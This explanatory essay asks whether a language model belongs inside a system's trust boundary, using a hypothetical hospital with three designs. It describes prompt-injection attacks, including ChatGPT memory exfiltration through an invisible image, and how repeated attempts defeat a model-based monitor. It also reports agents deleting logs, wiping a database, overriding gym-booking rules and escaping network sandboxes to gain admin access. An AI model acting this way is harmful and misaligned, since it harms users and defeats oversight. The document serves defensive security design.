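# Deciding whether a language model may sit inside a system's trust boundary

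## What it means to put a language model inside a trust boundary

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. People use such models to summarise documents, answer questions and operate other software. Organisations that hold sensitive data, such as hospitals, banks and public authorities, have to decide whether a model may read, learn from or act on those data, and how far the rest of the system may rely on what the model does. Security engineers would describe this as deciding whether the model belongs inside or outside a trust boundary, the line in a system where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust.

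No single standard appears to settle whether a language model may sit inside a system's trust boundary. Whoever decides must combine ideas from older computer security, privacy rules and recent research on language models. The decision is also harder because "inside" has two meanings, and published work often fails to distinguish them.

### A hospital with three designs

A hypothetical hospital receives referral letters from general practitioners and wants software to help with them. Its managers are considering three designs.

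- Design A uses a hosted model, which an outside provider runs on its own computers. The hospital sends the text of a referral letter, the model returns a summary, and a clinician reads it. The model has no tools, so it can do nothing except return text.
- Design B uses an open-weight model. Its developer has published the weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model writes), so anyone can download and run it. The hospital runs it on site and fine-tunes it, which means training it further, on the hospital's past letters.
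- Design C is an agent, a model whose output can set off actions through other software. It reads incoming letters and e-mail, searches patient records and books appointments.

### The terms

Trust boundaries are common in ordinary computing. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives as examples the lines between the public internet and a private network, between two virtual machines, and between the memory of a user's program and that of the operating system's core. Designers draw these lines on a diagram of how data move through the system. When a request crosses a boundary, the system usually needs to check who sent it and whether the sender is allowed to make it. The receiving side may also have to treat incoming data as suspect, or block them. According to the same guidance, health information protected by HIPAA, the American health privacy law, should in some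 cases not cross a trust boundary at all. In design A, every letter crosses a trust boundary on its way to the provider.

A system's trusted computing base is the set of components whose failure or compromise would break its security. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the American standards agency, describes it as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. The word "trusted" is misleading here, since it means only that the system's security depends on a component, whether or not that component deserves trust. A flimsy lock on a hospital's drug cupboard belongs to the trusted base if it is the only thing keeping visitors from the morphine.

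An especially important part of that base for agents is the reference monitor, a component outside the model that checks every requested action against a policy and allows or refuses it. The idea is about fifty years older than today's agents, and the requirements have hardly changed. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, which reproduces a control from NIST's catalogue, requires a monitor that is tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. An adversary can disable a monitor that can be altered or bypass one that is not always invoked, and a monitor too large to test completely may contain undiscovered flaws.

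In design C, the monitor would sit between the model's output and the booking system. When the model requests a slot on Tuesday, the monitor checks whether this agent may write to that clinic's calendar, and passes the request on only if it may. If the engineers exempt record searches from this check because it slows things down, only the model's own behaviour governs those searches. The model is then part of the trusted computing base, even if the diagram shows it outside.

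A threat model describes the adversaries the designers consider, what they can do and what they want. Microsoft advises teams to write down their security assumptions and ask what happens if they are false. Two of its sample assumptions fit the hospital worryingly well: that cloud services are inherently trustworthy, and that every logged-in user means no harm.

A threat model also determines which harms a safeguard leaves out, which is easy to miss. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) presents a reference monitor for agents, and its threat model excludes harm done by the agent's response text alone. Such a monitor would still have plenty to guard in an agent that books appointments. Design A produces only response text, so a guarantee with that exclusion would give it very little protection.

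### Two senses of "inside"

A language model can be inside a trust boundary in two senses. It has access if the organisation lets it see sensitive data, and there is reliance on it if the system's security depends on the model behaving well.

The word "trust" probably contributes to the confusion. *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, a post of musings on the Shostack + Friends Blog, suggests that "trust" includes privacy, which "security" tends to leave out. It also suggests that the word comes from the trusted computing base, of which people say "We trust that it works right." "Trust" can therefore refer to access, which is most of what privacy involves, or to reliance on something to work right.

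Either can occur without the other. Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent and its model may be fully hostile, and they keep both out of the trusted computing base. Yet they treat the channel to the model's provider as internal, and assume that the provider does not collude with the attacker. Whatever the agent reads may therefore travel to the provider, while the security of the agent's actions rests on the monitor. That is access without reliance. (They add that an organisation can drop the assumption about the provider by running the model inside the isolated environment.)

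A system can rely on a model that has no access to sensitive data. The hospital might, for example, put a small model in front of design C to read incoming e-mail and discard anything that looks like an attack. This filter never sees a patient record, but if it fails, hostile text reaches an agent that does. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, has similar components. One language-model classifier affects which content reaches the agent, and another affects which actions go through. The paper lists as a limitation that both are inside the trusted computing base, and it makes reducing the dependence on them a priority.

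Access and reliance call for different remedies. An organisation worried about access can withhold data, remove names, or change who runs the model. These measures don't reduce reliance, which falls only when something other than the model can stop a bad output from taking effect. A rough test for reliance is to suppose the model produces its worst possible output and ask what would break.

Design A does not fully pass that test, because a summary that omits a penicillin allergy could harm a patient even when no tool is involved. Whether that counts as a security failure depends on whether the hospital's policy covers the accuracy of clinical information as well as its secrecy. The clinician is a check outside the model only while they still read the original letter.

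### Where published work mixes the senses

*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose outputs need validation before execution. A few lines later, the survey lists "core model weights and system prompt" (the operator's standing instructions to the model) as the first items in the trusted computing base. The rest of the list is the machinery that runs tools, the store of passwords and keys, and the pipeline that indexes the organisation's own documents.

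On a charitable reading, an operator can protect the file of weights against tampering without trusting what the model writes. But the survey defines the trusted computing base as the components whose compromise undermines the system's security, and it tells operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. If the surrounding checks can withstand a model that does this, tampered weights should add little to the danger from its actions. The system was relying on the model after all if tampering would still be a disaster. A hospital that copied the list into its security plan would have to work out whether it meant only to protect the weights or also to rely on the model's behavior.

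There is a similar tension between two papers that analyse the same eleven attacks on real products, mostly because one describes how people build agents and the other prescribes how they should. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, observe that in many systems the model becomes "a central part of the TCB", even though it behaves probabilistically. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that designers must treat the model as an untrusted component and place the operating system, the isolation machinery, the policy and the reference monitor in the trusted base. If an agent's only protection against e-mailing a record to a stranger is training that discourages it, the model is in the trusted base by default, perhaps without anyone having chosen to put it there.

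Definitions of the trusted computing base differ, which adds to the confusion. Christodorescu and colleagues define it as something that the attacker cannot influence. Anyone who can e-mail the hospital can influence the model in design C, so the model could not qualify under that definition, however much the system relied on it. The definition by consequences, which includes any component whose failure would break security, is more useful for the hospital because it reveals unintended dependencies. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes an architecture that clearly keeps language models out of the trusted base, which it builds from parsers, policy checks and an audit log.

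### How data enter and leave

A model can get access to data in several ways. The simplest is the prompt, the text that a user or program submits. Software can also search a collection of documents and paste the relevant passages into the prompt, a technique called retrieval. When the model calls a tool, the tool's result comes back as further text. Some systems have a memory, which stores notes from earlier sessions and feeds them back in later ones. Fine-tuning differs from all of these because it changes the model's weights, so traces of the training text may remain in the model for every later user.

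Answers are the obvious way out. A tool call is another, since the search terms or the body of an e-mail can themselves contain sensitive data, and logs keep copies of much of this traffic for whoever can read them. In the hospital the paths look like this:

| Path | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In: prompt | Referral letter | Referral letter | Incoming letters and e-mail |
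| In: retrieved documents | None | None | Patient records |
| In: fine-tuning | None by the hospital | Past letters | None |
| In: tool results | None | None | Replies from the booking system |
| In: stored memory | None | None | Notes between tasks, if switched on |
| Out: answers | Summary | Summary | Booking confirmation |
| Out: tool calls | None | None | Search terms, booking details |
| Out: logs | Hospital's and provider's | Hospital's | Hospital's and those of connected services |

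*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an attack that relied on the model's ability to both write to memory and read from it. A web page or document contained a prompt injection, which is text from an outsider that the model follows as if it were an instruction. ChatGPT's application for Mac computers saved the injected text in its memory. From then on, the application sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the stolen text, in answers that looked ordinary.

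Reading sensitive data is different from leaking it. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates internal exposure from external leakage. For a given query, exposure concerns the set U of sensitive items that the system selects and feeds into its computation, while leakage concerns the set V of sensitive items that an attacker can recover from what they can observe. A system can draw on fifty records while V stays empty, or it can leak part of a record through the arguments of a tool call even when its answer looks harmless.

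How much leakage one finds therefore depends on which exits one monitors. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a healthcare workflow much like design C, except that several agents share the work. The scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that would have passed any review of its output, but it also sent the patient's complete medical record in a message to the verification agent.

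They then built a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios covering seven channels: final outputs, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs and files. The large-scale measurements cover only three of these. Across 4,979 runs, teams of agents leaked in 27.2% of final outputs, 46.7% of shared memories and 68.8% of messages between agents. At least one of the three leaked in 68.9% of runs, so roughly 42 runs out of every 100 leaked only through shared memory or messages between agents, which a reviewer of final outputs would miss.

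For those percentages, El Yagoubi and colleagues counted a leak whenever a protected field appeared in a channel where the task did not require it, even if no outsider ever read that channel. Huang and colleagues would class many of these events only as exposure. The stricter count suits an organisation whose legal duties cover internal data sharing, as a hospital's often do, but it does not estimate how often an attacker would succeed. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones, so the rates may have changed a lot. The list of channels should stay relevant for longer, because it depends on how people connect agents.

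### Five questions about the model

With an adversary in mind and the paths laid out, the hospital has five things to find out about each design.

1. How critical are the data, meaning how much harm would follow if someone disclosed them, altered them or made them unavailable?
2. How much of its training data has the model memorised, in the sense that somebody could recover the text from the weights?
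3. What supply-chain evidence shows that the weights, code and training data come from where the supplier claims, and that nobody tampered with them on the way?
4. What can the model read, change or contact with the tools and credentials it holds?
5. If the computer running the model offers remote attestation, a signed statement by the hardware about which software it is running, what does that statement prove?

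## The case for withholding trust from the model

Some security specialists start by distrusting the model, however those five questions are answered, but they differ over what to withhold from it. Six government agencies want to limit access by keeping AI agents away from sensitive data and important tasks. A group of researchers from universities and AI companies would let a model read sensitive data, but would limit reliance on it so that no security property of the system depends on how the model behaves.

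### Keeping agents to low-risk work

In May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly issued the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and say that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". This advice applies directly to design C. It barely covers designs A and B, which only write summaries for people to read and which the agencies would class as generative AI.

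The agencies sort the dangers into five classes and give a scenario for each.

- Privilege risks arise when an agent holds more permissions than its task needs. A company gives a procurement agent wide access to its finances, e-mail and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions and approves payments. The logs look normal, because the payments went through under the agent's own identity.
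- Design and configuration risks come from the way people set a system up. A customer-support agent checks permissions once, at start-up, and keeps relying on the old answer after an attacker has taken over its scheduling component.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that act in ways nobody intended, or that outsiders manipulate. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a patch and tidy up the firewall logs while it is there, and the agent deletes the logs.
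- Structural risks come from the connections between components. A small planning fault makes several agents pass vague subtasks around until the system runs short of resources. Some then produce false outputs, others accept these as true, and one agent picks a malicious tool.
- Accountability risks appear when a shared decision goes wrong, such as a payment that several agents approved, and nobody can work out from the fragmented logs which of them caused the error.

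Most of this would be familiar to anyone who has run a large computer system, and the agencies want organisations to handle AI within their existing security frameworks. They single agents out mainly because nobody can yet predict or test them well. Agents can behave in ways their makers did not foresee, and oversight rules written for people do not always work for them. The results of existing evaluations can change with slight differences in wording, and the evaluations only partly reflect real working conditions. The agencies conclude that these gaps make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

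Agents' speed adds to the risk. They can act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, which covers the UK National Cyber Security Centre's summary of the guidance. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* reports that an agent wiped the production database at the start-up PocketOS in nine seconds. Until testing and standards improve, the Five Eyes agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

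They also suggest looking for a simpler solution first. For repetitive work, an organisation should consider all its options, including dropping low-value processes. If the hospital's clerks spend their mornings copying details out of referral letters, the hospital could ask general practitioners to fill in an electronic form, which ordinary software can read. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, similarly advises developers, on technical grounds, not to give a model a problem that predictable code can solve.

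### How strict the rule is, and what it costs

The agencies may not mean "only" literally. Elsewhere in the same document, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend phased deployment with growing access and autonomy, and describe the approvals an agent should need for high-stakes actions. They close by advising organisations to begin with low-risk tasks. CISA, one of the two American agencies, also uses "begin with" in its announcement, reprinted in HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) likewise spoke of starting with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope".

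The rule is probably a starting point rather than a permanent ban. Design C would still be refused for now, since patient records are sensitive under any interpretation. It's harder to say when that should change. The guidance leaves the decision to continuous evaluation, even though the agencies have a low opinion of the evaluations available.

It is also hard to know which tasks are low-risk. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. Almost anyone would have considered booking a gym class low-risk. The danger came from what the assistant could change, and in design C the same behaviour could make a patient lose their place in a queue for surgery.

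In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of Britain's NCSC calls for more research into how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions in automated cyber defence really are low-risk. He also says that defence may fall behind because attackers can use agents freely while defenders have to worry about breaking things. Few hospitals face comparable competition over appointment bookings. A hospital that withholds trust from a model gives up savings in staff time and perhaps shorter waits for patients.

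A ban could also push staff towards unapproved tools. A clerk with forty letters to summarise can paste them into a free chatbot on a phone, and the hospital would have no contract with the provider, no logs and no idea that it had happened. There is little evidence for this effect. ITPro has reported that security teams at UK firms cannot track what workers share with AI applications, whether or not the firm has approved them. This shows a lack of oversight, but not that bans cause the sharing. It also suggests that approving a tool will not by itself restore oversight.

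### The model as an untrusted process

Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that by August the NCSC had issued interim advice against relying solely on safeguards built into the model. For higher-risk deployments, the NCSC recommends a robust sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach), network connections that are off by default, and short-lived credentials. The interim advice, which formal guidance will eventually replace, already moves some way from limiting the task towards limiting what the agent can do while performing it.

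*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* generalizes that second approach by comparing the model to a process, a running program under an operating system. Operating systems run untrusted programs. A process cannot write to the disk or use the network by itself. It has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which blocks anything the process isn't allowed to do. The kernel can enforce these limits without determining whether the program is sound, faulty or malicious.

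The paper proposes the same arrangement for agents, with the reference monitor replacing the kernel. The security argument should then hold for any model, including one with a hidden backdoor or aims of its own. An attempt that the monitor blocks does not count as a security violation.

Much of the case for withholding trust rests on the poor record of the alternative, training the model to resist attack. Researchers tried that for years with image classifiers, and attackers kept finding ways around the defences. Attackers have done the same with language models, with little more effort. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always defeat defences that rely on the model itself to tell instructions from data. It offers no proof, but a hospital planning for a determined adversary would be unwise to assume the conjecture is wrong.

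The design follows five principles, most of them decades old. These include least privilege, complete mediation and tamper resistance. Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task requires, so an agent booking for one patient cannot open another patient's record. Complete mediation means the monitor checks every request. Tamper resistance means the monitor resists alteration, and the requirement now covers the policy too.

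Secure information flow concerns where data go after the agent has legitimately obtained them. Design C might have permission to read a record and to send an e-mail, but not to put the record in the e-mail. Engineers can enforce this with information flow control, which labels data by origin and sensitivity and applies rules about where labelled data may go. The fifth principle, which the paper calls the human weak link, is that users click through prompts they don't understand, administrators write loose policies, and developers leave bugs in monitors.

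This approach still requires trust in other components. The trusted computing base has to include the monitor, the policy, the machinery beneath them, any data labels, the code that updates those labels, and any parts of a tool that help enforce the rules. All of these must withstand the model, because the paper treats it as a possible attacker of the components that confine it. The advantage is that people can inspect these components. An administrator can trace a refusal to a written rule, and engineers can check the rules against a specification. Narrowing the set of permitted actions also never allows something the policy used to forbid, as long as the enforcement works and the meaning of the rules stays fixed.

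NCC Group reaches similar conclusions by comparing the model to an overconfident intern whom strangers can easily influence. Its rule is that a model deserves no more trust than whoever wrote the least trusted text it has read. In design C, that could be anyone who can e-mail the hospital. A stranger has no right to search patient records, so the agent should not be able to search them while the stranger's e-mail is in its prompt.

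Splitting the work between two models doesn't automatically solve this. If one model reads the e-mail and passes a summary to another that holds the tools, the summary is untrusted too. For systems that cannot separate the two, NCC Group's fallback is to hold each action until a person confirms it through a button the agent doesn't control. The hospital could not run design C as drawn under this rule or under the agencies' advice.

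### A guard that works 99 times in 100

A second model is a weak foundation for a monitor, although it could read each request in context and refuse anything suspicious without anyone having to write rules. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why by comparing it with the no-execute bit, a feature of ordinary processors that marks an area of memory as holding only data. The processor will never run anything in that area as a program, whatever an attacker puts there. A model that refuses suspicious requests only most of the time doesn't provide that kind of guarantee, so it is a poor basis for the rest of a system's security.

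There are three arguments against relying on a trusted computing base made of language models. A monitor that blocks 99% of unauthorised access attempts still allows 1%, which an attacker can exploit. Nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy, whereas engineers can sometimes prove this of conventional software. And because models work internally with continuous numbers rather than a fixed list of commands, attackers can use search techniques to find inputs that look harmless but cause a policy violation.

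The 1% failure rate understates the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each hostile e-mail had an independent 1% chance of getting past the monitor, an attacker who sent 100 of them would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 300 e-mails, the probability is about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal could do considerably better. The 1% is also an average, so attackers can improve their odds by choosing e-mails that are more likely to get through.

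Christodorescu and colleagues suggest still using models for security, but correcting their decisions with outside facts that don't depend on the model. A system called SkillFence does this by using a person's browsing history and installed apps to catch a voice assistant's mistakes. The hospital could similarly check that the clinic an agent has chosen matches the specialty on the referral form. But Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on a probabilistic base.

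### The policy still has to be right

A perfectly reliable monitor enforces whatever policy it is given, even a bad one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes how to verify that a policy captures what users and organisations want among the open research problems.

Permissions are harder to set for an agent than for a phone app. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. The permissions an agent needs depend on its task, which the user describes in a sentence. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, saying that the work is finished. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions ought to change,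 but by then the agent has read text that outsiders may have written. Clearing the agent's context and working out a new policy would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

Ideally, a program would translate the written instructions into formal rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* requires the instructions and the rules to agree on what to authorise in every situation the system can reach. No program can check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous. For example, an instruction not to share sensitive data leaves open what counts as sensitive. Existing translators mostly use a language model and don't validate the result. Because the model then writes the policy, it is back inside the trusted computing base, from which the designers had excluded it.

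Information flow control has a similar gap, because designers can currently only assume that a model's output carries the labels of every source it has read. Once design C has read a patient record and an outside e-mail, everything it writes counts as both confidential and suspect, even a note that the clinic opens at nine. A strict rule would block that note, while a looser one would need someone to approve exceptions, which brings back the person clicking through prompts.

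There is also evidence that capable agents can break out of the surrounding system. The paper discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, with no outside attacker directing them, got around restrictions on their network access by using a shared service that supplied software packages. This happened during internal training and evaluation, with some safeguards switched off. The service could make internet requests on the agents' behalf, and separately sandboxed agents could leave messages for one another in it. The agents then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

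The paper's explanation is that the containment broke its own principles, since the package service offered a path that nobody had fully mediated. That is fair, but it would fit almost any escape after the fact, and a hospital has fewer security engineers than OpenAI. But the hospital's problem is also much smaller. Its agent needs a few narrow functions, such as finding and reserving a free slot, and doesn't need to install software, so staff could write the policy by hand. Progent, a language for writing such policies, cut the attack success rate from 41.2% to 2.2% in one benchmark result that Christodorescu and colleagues cite.

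Even a correct handwritten policy would not prevent some harms. A false claim of urgency in a referral letter could lead the agent to give one patient a slot that another needed more, without any hidden instruction. The monitor would allow the booking because both the agent and the booking were permitted and the clinic was the right one. To prevent this, the hospital would need a clinician, or some source other than the letter, to confirm that the case was urgent.

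## The case for trusting the model under stated conditions

Some researchers and companies would let a model handle sensitive data, and even rely on it, if certain conditions hold. One research proposal sets conditions on the environment in which the model runs. Buyers of commercial models can instead trust whoever runs the model, either a supplier bound by contract or their own IT department. The AI laboratories also argue for trust on the grounds that they have trained their models to resist manipulation.

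### The model as a trusted third party

Two people who don't trust each other can still compare secrets if both trust a third party to see the secrets. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a machine-learning model as that third party, in an arrangement called a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The model reads everyone's private data in a sealed setting, and only answers of an agreed form can leave.

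Their first example is the millionaires' problem, a classic puzzle in cryptography. Two people want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much money they have. They agree on four things:

- a model, such as Google's Gemma;
- a prompt, which tells the model to answer "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise;
- a limit on the inputs, which must be 32-bit integers;
- a limit on the outputs, which can only be "first" or "second".

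If Alice has £3 million and Bob has £2 million, each gives a figure to the environment and both get back the word "first".

More generally, several parties hold private data x₁, …, xₙ and want to compute y = F(x₁, …, xₙ) for an agreed function F. The result should be correct, and it should be private, meaning that nobody learns about anyone else's data. But the answer itself always reveals something. Bob now knows that Alice has more than £2 million, and he would have learned the same from a cryptographic protocol. If he could repeat the question with false figures, he could halve the range each time and work out Alice's fortune in about 32 rounds. The parties therefore also need to limit how many queries the environment accepts.

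Shumailov and colleagues require three properties before anyone trusts such a model.

- Statelessness means that the model cannot memorise, learn from or keep anything it reads. Nothing can then leak to a later user, and the model cannot treat people differently because of what they asked before.
- Explicit information flow control means that the routes by which data enter and leave stay fixed. Users must also be able to verify that the environment is using the agreed model, prompt and limits.
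- The model must be trustworthy and capable, so that it can do the task and behaves as the parties expect.

An imaginary machine illustrates the argument. Engineers build an open model into a chip, X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints. They put it in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and cut the power between uses to erase its memory. The machine can answer only with a number from 1 to 10.

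Two people can compare numbers privately without a trusted model, because cryptography already does this with mathematical guarantees. In multi-party computation, several people compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. In a zero-knowledge proof, one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing why. Both methods require writing the task as a precise circuit of logical operations, and larger circuits take more computation. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of two companies that want to count how many age groups they both sell to. With five age groups, each company's secret is a row of five ones and zeros, and the circuit is small enough that cryptography probably takes less computation than running a model.

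Trusting a model becomes attractive when nobody can write the task as a circuit. For example, rival research groups might want to know whether they are working on the same question, or a regulator might want a yes-or-no answer about whether a firm stores personal data carelessly. The hospital could have a similar problem if a drug company wants to keep its trial's entry criteria secret and the hospital wants to do the same with the patient's record. A model could read both and return only "eligible" or "not eligible".

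Shumailov and colleagues admit that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. They call the underlying assumptions heuristic and describe all three properties as "currently only partially achievable". Better engineering could help, but some of the weakness is permanent. An instruction in ordinary language may not correspond to any exact function F, in which case nobody can prove that the answer is correct.

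Gemini 1.5 Flash did badly in the paper's own test of a model's capability. For a thousand random graphs (networks of points joined by lines), the model had to judge whether a given colouring used three colours without giving two joined points the same one. It was right only 35% of the time. It recognised just 14% of the correct colourings, and 17% of those it approved were wrong. The prompt probably hurt the results, since it described the colours as numbered 1 to 3 and then gave an example containing a colour 0. The model is also old, so the figures are of little use for judging current models. However, it wrote correct code for checking a colouring more often than it checked one correctly itself. That finding may still hold, and it suggests leaving exact tasks to ordinary software.

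The parties rely less on the model for secrecy because the environment limits even a malicious model to answering with one of two words. But the model could choose its word to reveal something other than what the parties had agreed on. Someone outside the model can arrange this more easily when the inputs are free text than when they are integers. For example, the drug company could hide an instruction in its criteria to answer "eligible" only if the patient has a particular illness.

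Choosing the model is also difficult. An open model makes full verification practical, but attackers can study its weights and search for inputs that fool it. Attackers can't do this with a closed model, but the parties then find it much harder to check what is running. In both cases, Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has already vetted the model and found no backdoors.

None of the hospital's three designs would fit this environment. Design A produces free-text summaries, so limiting its outputs does little. Design B's weights may contain traces of earlier patients' letters, which breaks the rule that only the supplied data can influence the answer. Design C needs tools and perhaps memory. The environment would suit a narrower job, such as marking each letter "urgent", "routine" or "unclear". The hospital would still need evidence that the model marks letters correctly and that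 no general practitioner can get it to mark everything urgent.

### Trusting the supplier

A hospital that wants free-text summaries can seek assurance from the organisation running the model. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, describes a hosted model as a "two-way trust boundary" because the provider may mishandle what a bank sends, and the model's answers may reveal somebody else's data. FINOS advises banks to examine a provider's practices and to require encryption, retention limits and secure deletion in the contract. It also finds that business services usually protect data better than free ones, which often use people's inputs to improve their models.

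By default, OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, both promise not to train on business customers' data. Customers have to ask for a separate promise not to keep their data, usually called zero data retention. The table compares the two companies' terms for selling access to software developers, according to OpenAI's developer documentation and Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

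| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training on customer data | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's express permission |
| Zero retention | Needs OpenAI's approval | On request, for each organisation separately |
| Services outside zero retention | Stored files and conversations, batch jobs, fine-tuning, hosted agents | Stored files, batch jobs, code execution, hosted agents |
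| What the company may keep anyway | Images that may show child sexual abuse | Content that its safety systems flag, for up to two years, and whatever the law requires |
| Outside tools that the model contacts | The tool owner's terms apply | The tool owner's terms apply |

Without zero retention, OpenAI keeps logs, which can contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect someone from harm. Even with zero retention, OpenAI may hold an encrypted cache on its machines for up to 24 hours. The choice of region is also limited. For example, a customer can have data stored in the United Kingdom, but OpenAI doesn't offer processing there.

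The exclusions matter most for agents, because features such as stored files and long-running sessions depend on retained data. Design A could probably stay within zero retention by sending each letter as a plain request. If the hospital built design C on either company's hosted agent service, its sessions would not be covered by zero retention. Design B would also lose zero retention if the hospital moved it from its own computers to OpenAI's, because fine-tuning through OpenAI is excluded.

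A customer can easily step outside the terms by accident. If a customer with zero retention uses a feature that isn't eligible for it, Anthropic still accepts the request, and the feature's own retention rules apply. Under its separate arrangement for health data covered by HIPAA, Anthropic mostly blocks such requests with an error message. It advises organisations with patient data to use that arrangement, which relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs rather than immediate deletion. A hospital manager who insisted on zero retention because it sounded stricter could end up with the less suitable contract. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, switching on the "Development Partner Mode" setting also allows the company to train models on what the customer submits.

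### When the terms change with the model

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that conversations with its most capable models be kept for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations on a prompt, hoping one will work, and a system that discards each request immediately could miss the pattern. By default no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. If the safety systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records their access. Customers agree in the contract that this retention overrides any earlier promise of zero retention.

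The policy was awkward for regulated businesses, and OpenAI saw an opportunity. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' approaches. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) described a system in which automated checks look for patterns across related requests. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI staff receive only a narrow signal about the kind of misuse, without the text.

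Anthropic announced something similar in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes monitoring in which the data can stay in the customer's own cloud account and alerts go to the customer's staff. According to *Covered Models*, while this rolls out, eligible customers can use Anthropic's Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic can change or withdraw that concession. It has extended the 30-day rule to each new version, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

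OpenAI also reserves the right to deny particular customers zero retention on particular models, after telling them in writing. In one version, it keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs that people review only if the law requires it. In another, meant for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read content that its classifiers have flagged.

A hospital's privacy terms can therefore depend on which model it selects as well as which company it pays. The terms shouldn't change without the hospital noticing, since Anthropic refuses requests to Claude Fable 5 from organisations that have not enabled data retention. But an administrator trying to restore service quickly can enable retention and accept the new terms on a settings page. Someone responsible for patient data should have to approve that step.

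Certification offers some evidence that a provider keeps its promises. Anthropic, for example, makes available SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. Such a report can support a claim about who has access to the servers, but it provides no evidence that the model will summarise a letter accurately or ignore a hostile e-mail.

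Relying on a supplier works if the supplier does what it has promised, if the hospital uses only the features that the promise covers, and if nobody with legal power over the supplier demands the data. Courts can order a supplier to keep data it would otherwise delete. The hospital can check for itself which features it uses. For the other two conditions, it depends mostly on auditors, the supplier's reputation and the prospect of suing afterwards.

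### Running the model on site

The hospital can avoid depending on an outside provider by running the model on its own computers, as in design B. Letters then never leave the building, and the hospital decides what to log and when to delete it.

This moves the work of protecting the data to the hospital's own staff, who may be worse at it than a large provider's security team. They have to control access to the machine, install updates, notice intruders and get some assurance about the weights they downloaded. They can only choose models whose developers publish the weights, which rules out Claude Fable 5.2, for example.

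Running the model on a local machine, like having a contract, limits access but doesn't change how much the system relies on the model. A hostile e-mail could still cause design C to look up the wrong patient.

### Training the model to resist

AI laboratories try to reduce that problem in the model itself. Models receive instructions from several sources, so they need a rule for which ones to obey. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system messages first, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's requests and the text that tools return. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. An e-mail that design C fetches with a tool would have the lowest rank, so the model should ignore any order in it to send records elsewhere.

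OpenAI trained a small model on this ranking with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. In each exercise, one message gives a simple instruction, such as to answer only "yes" or "no", and a lower-ranked message is designed to make the model break it. The exercises are deliberately easy, so that a failure shows confusion about rank rather than about the task. A short program grades the responses, because a language model might make mistakes as a judge. OpenAI designed the set so that a model could not score well just by refusing everything.

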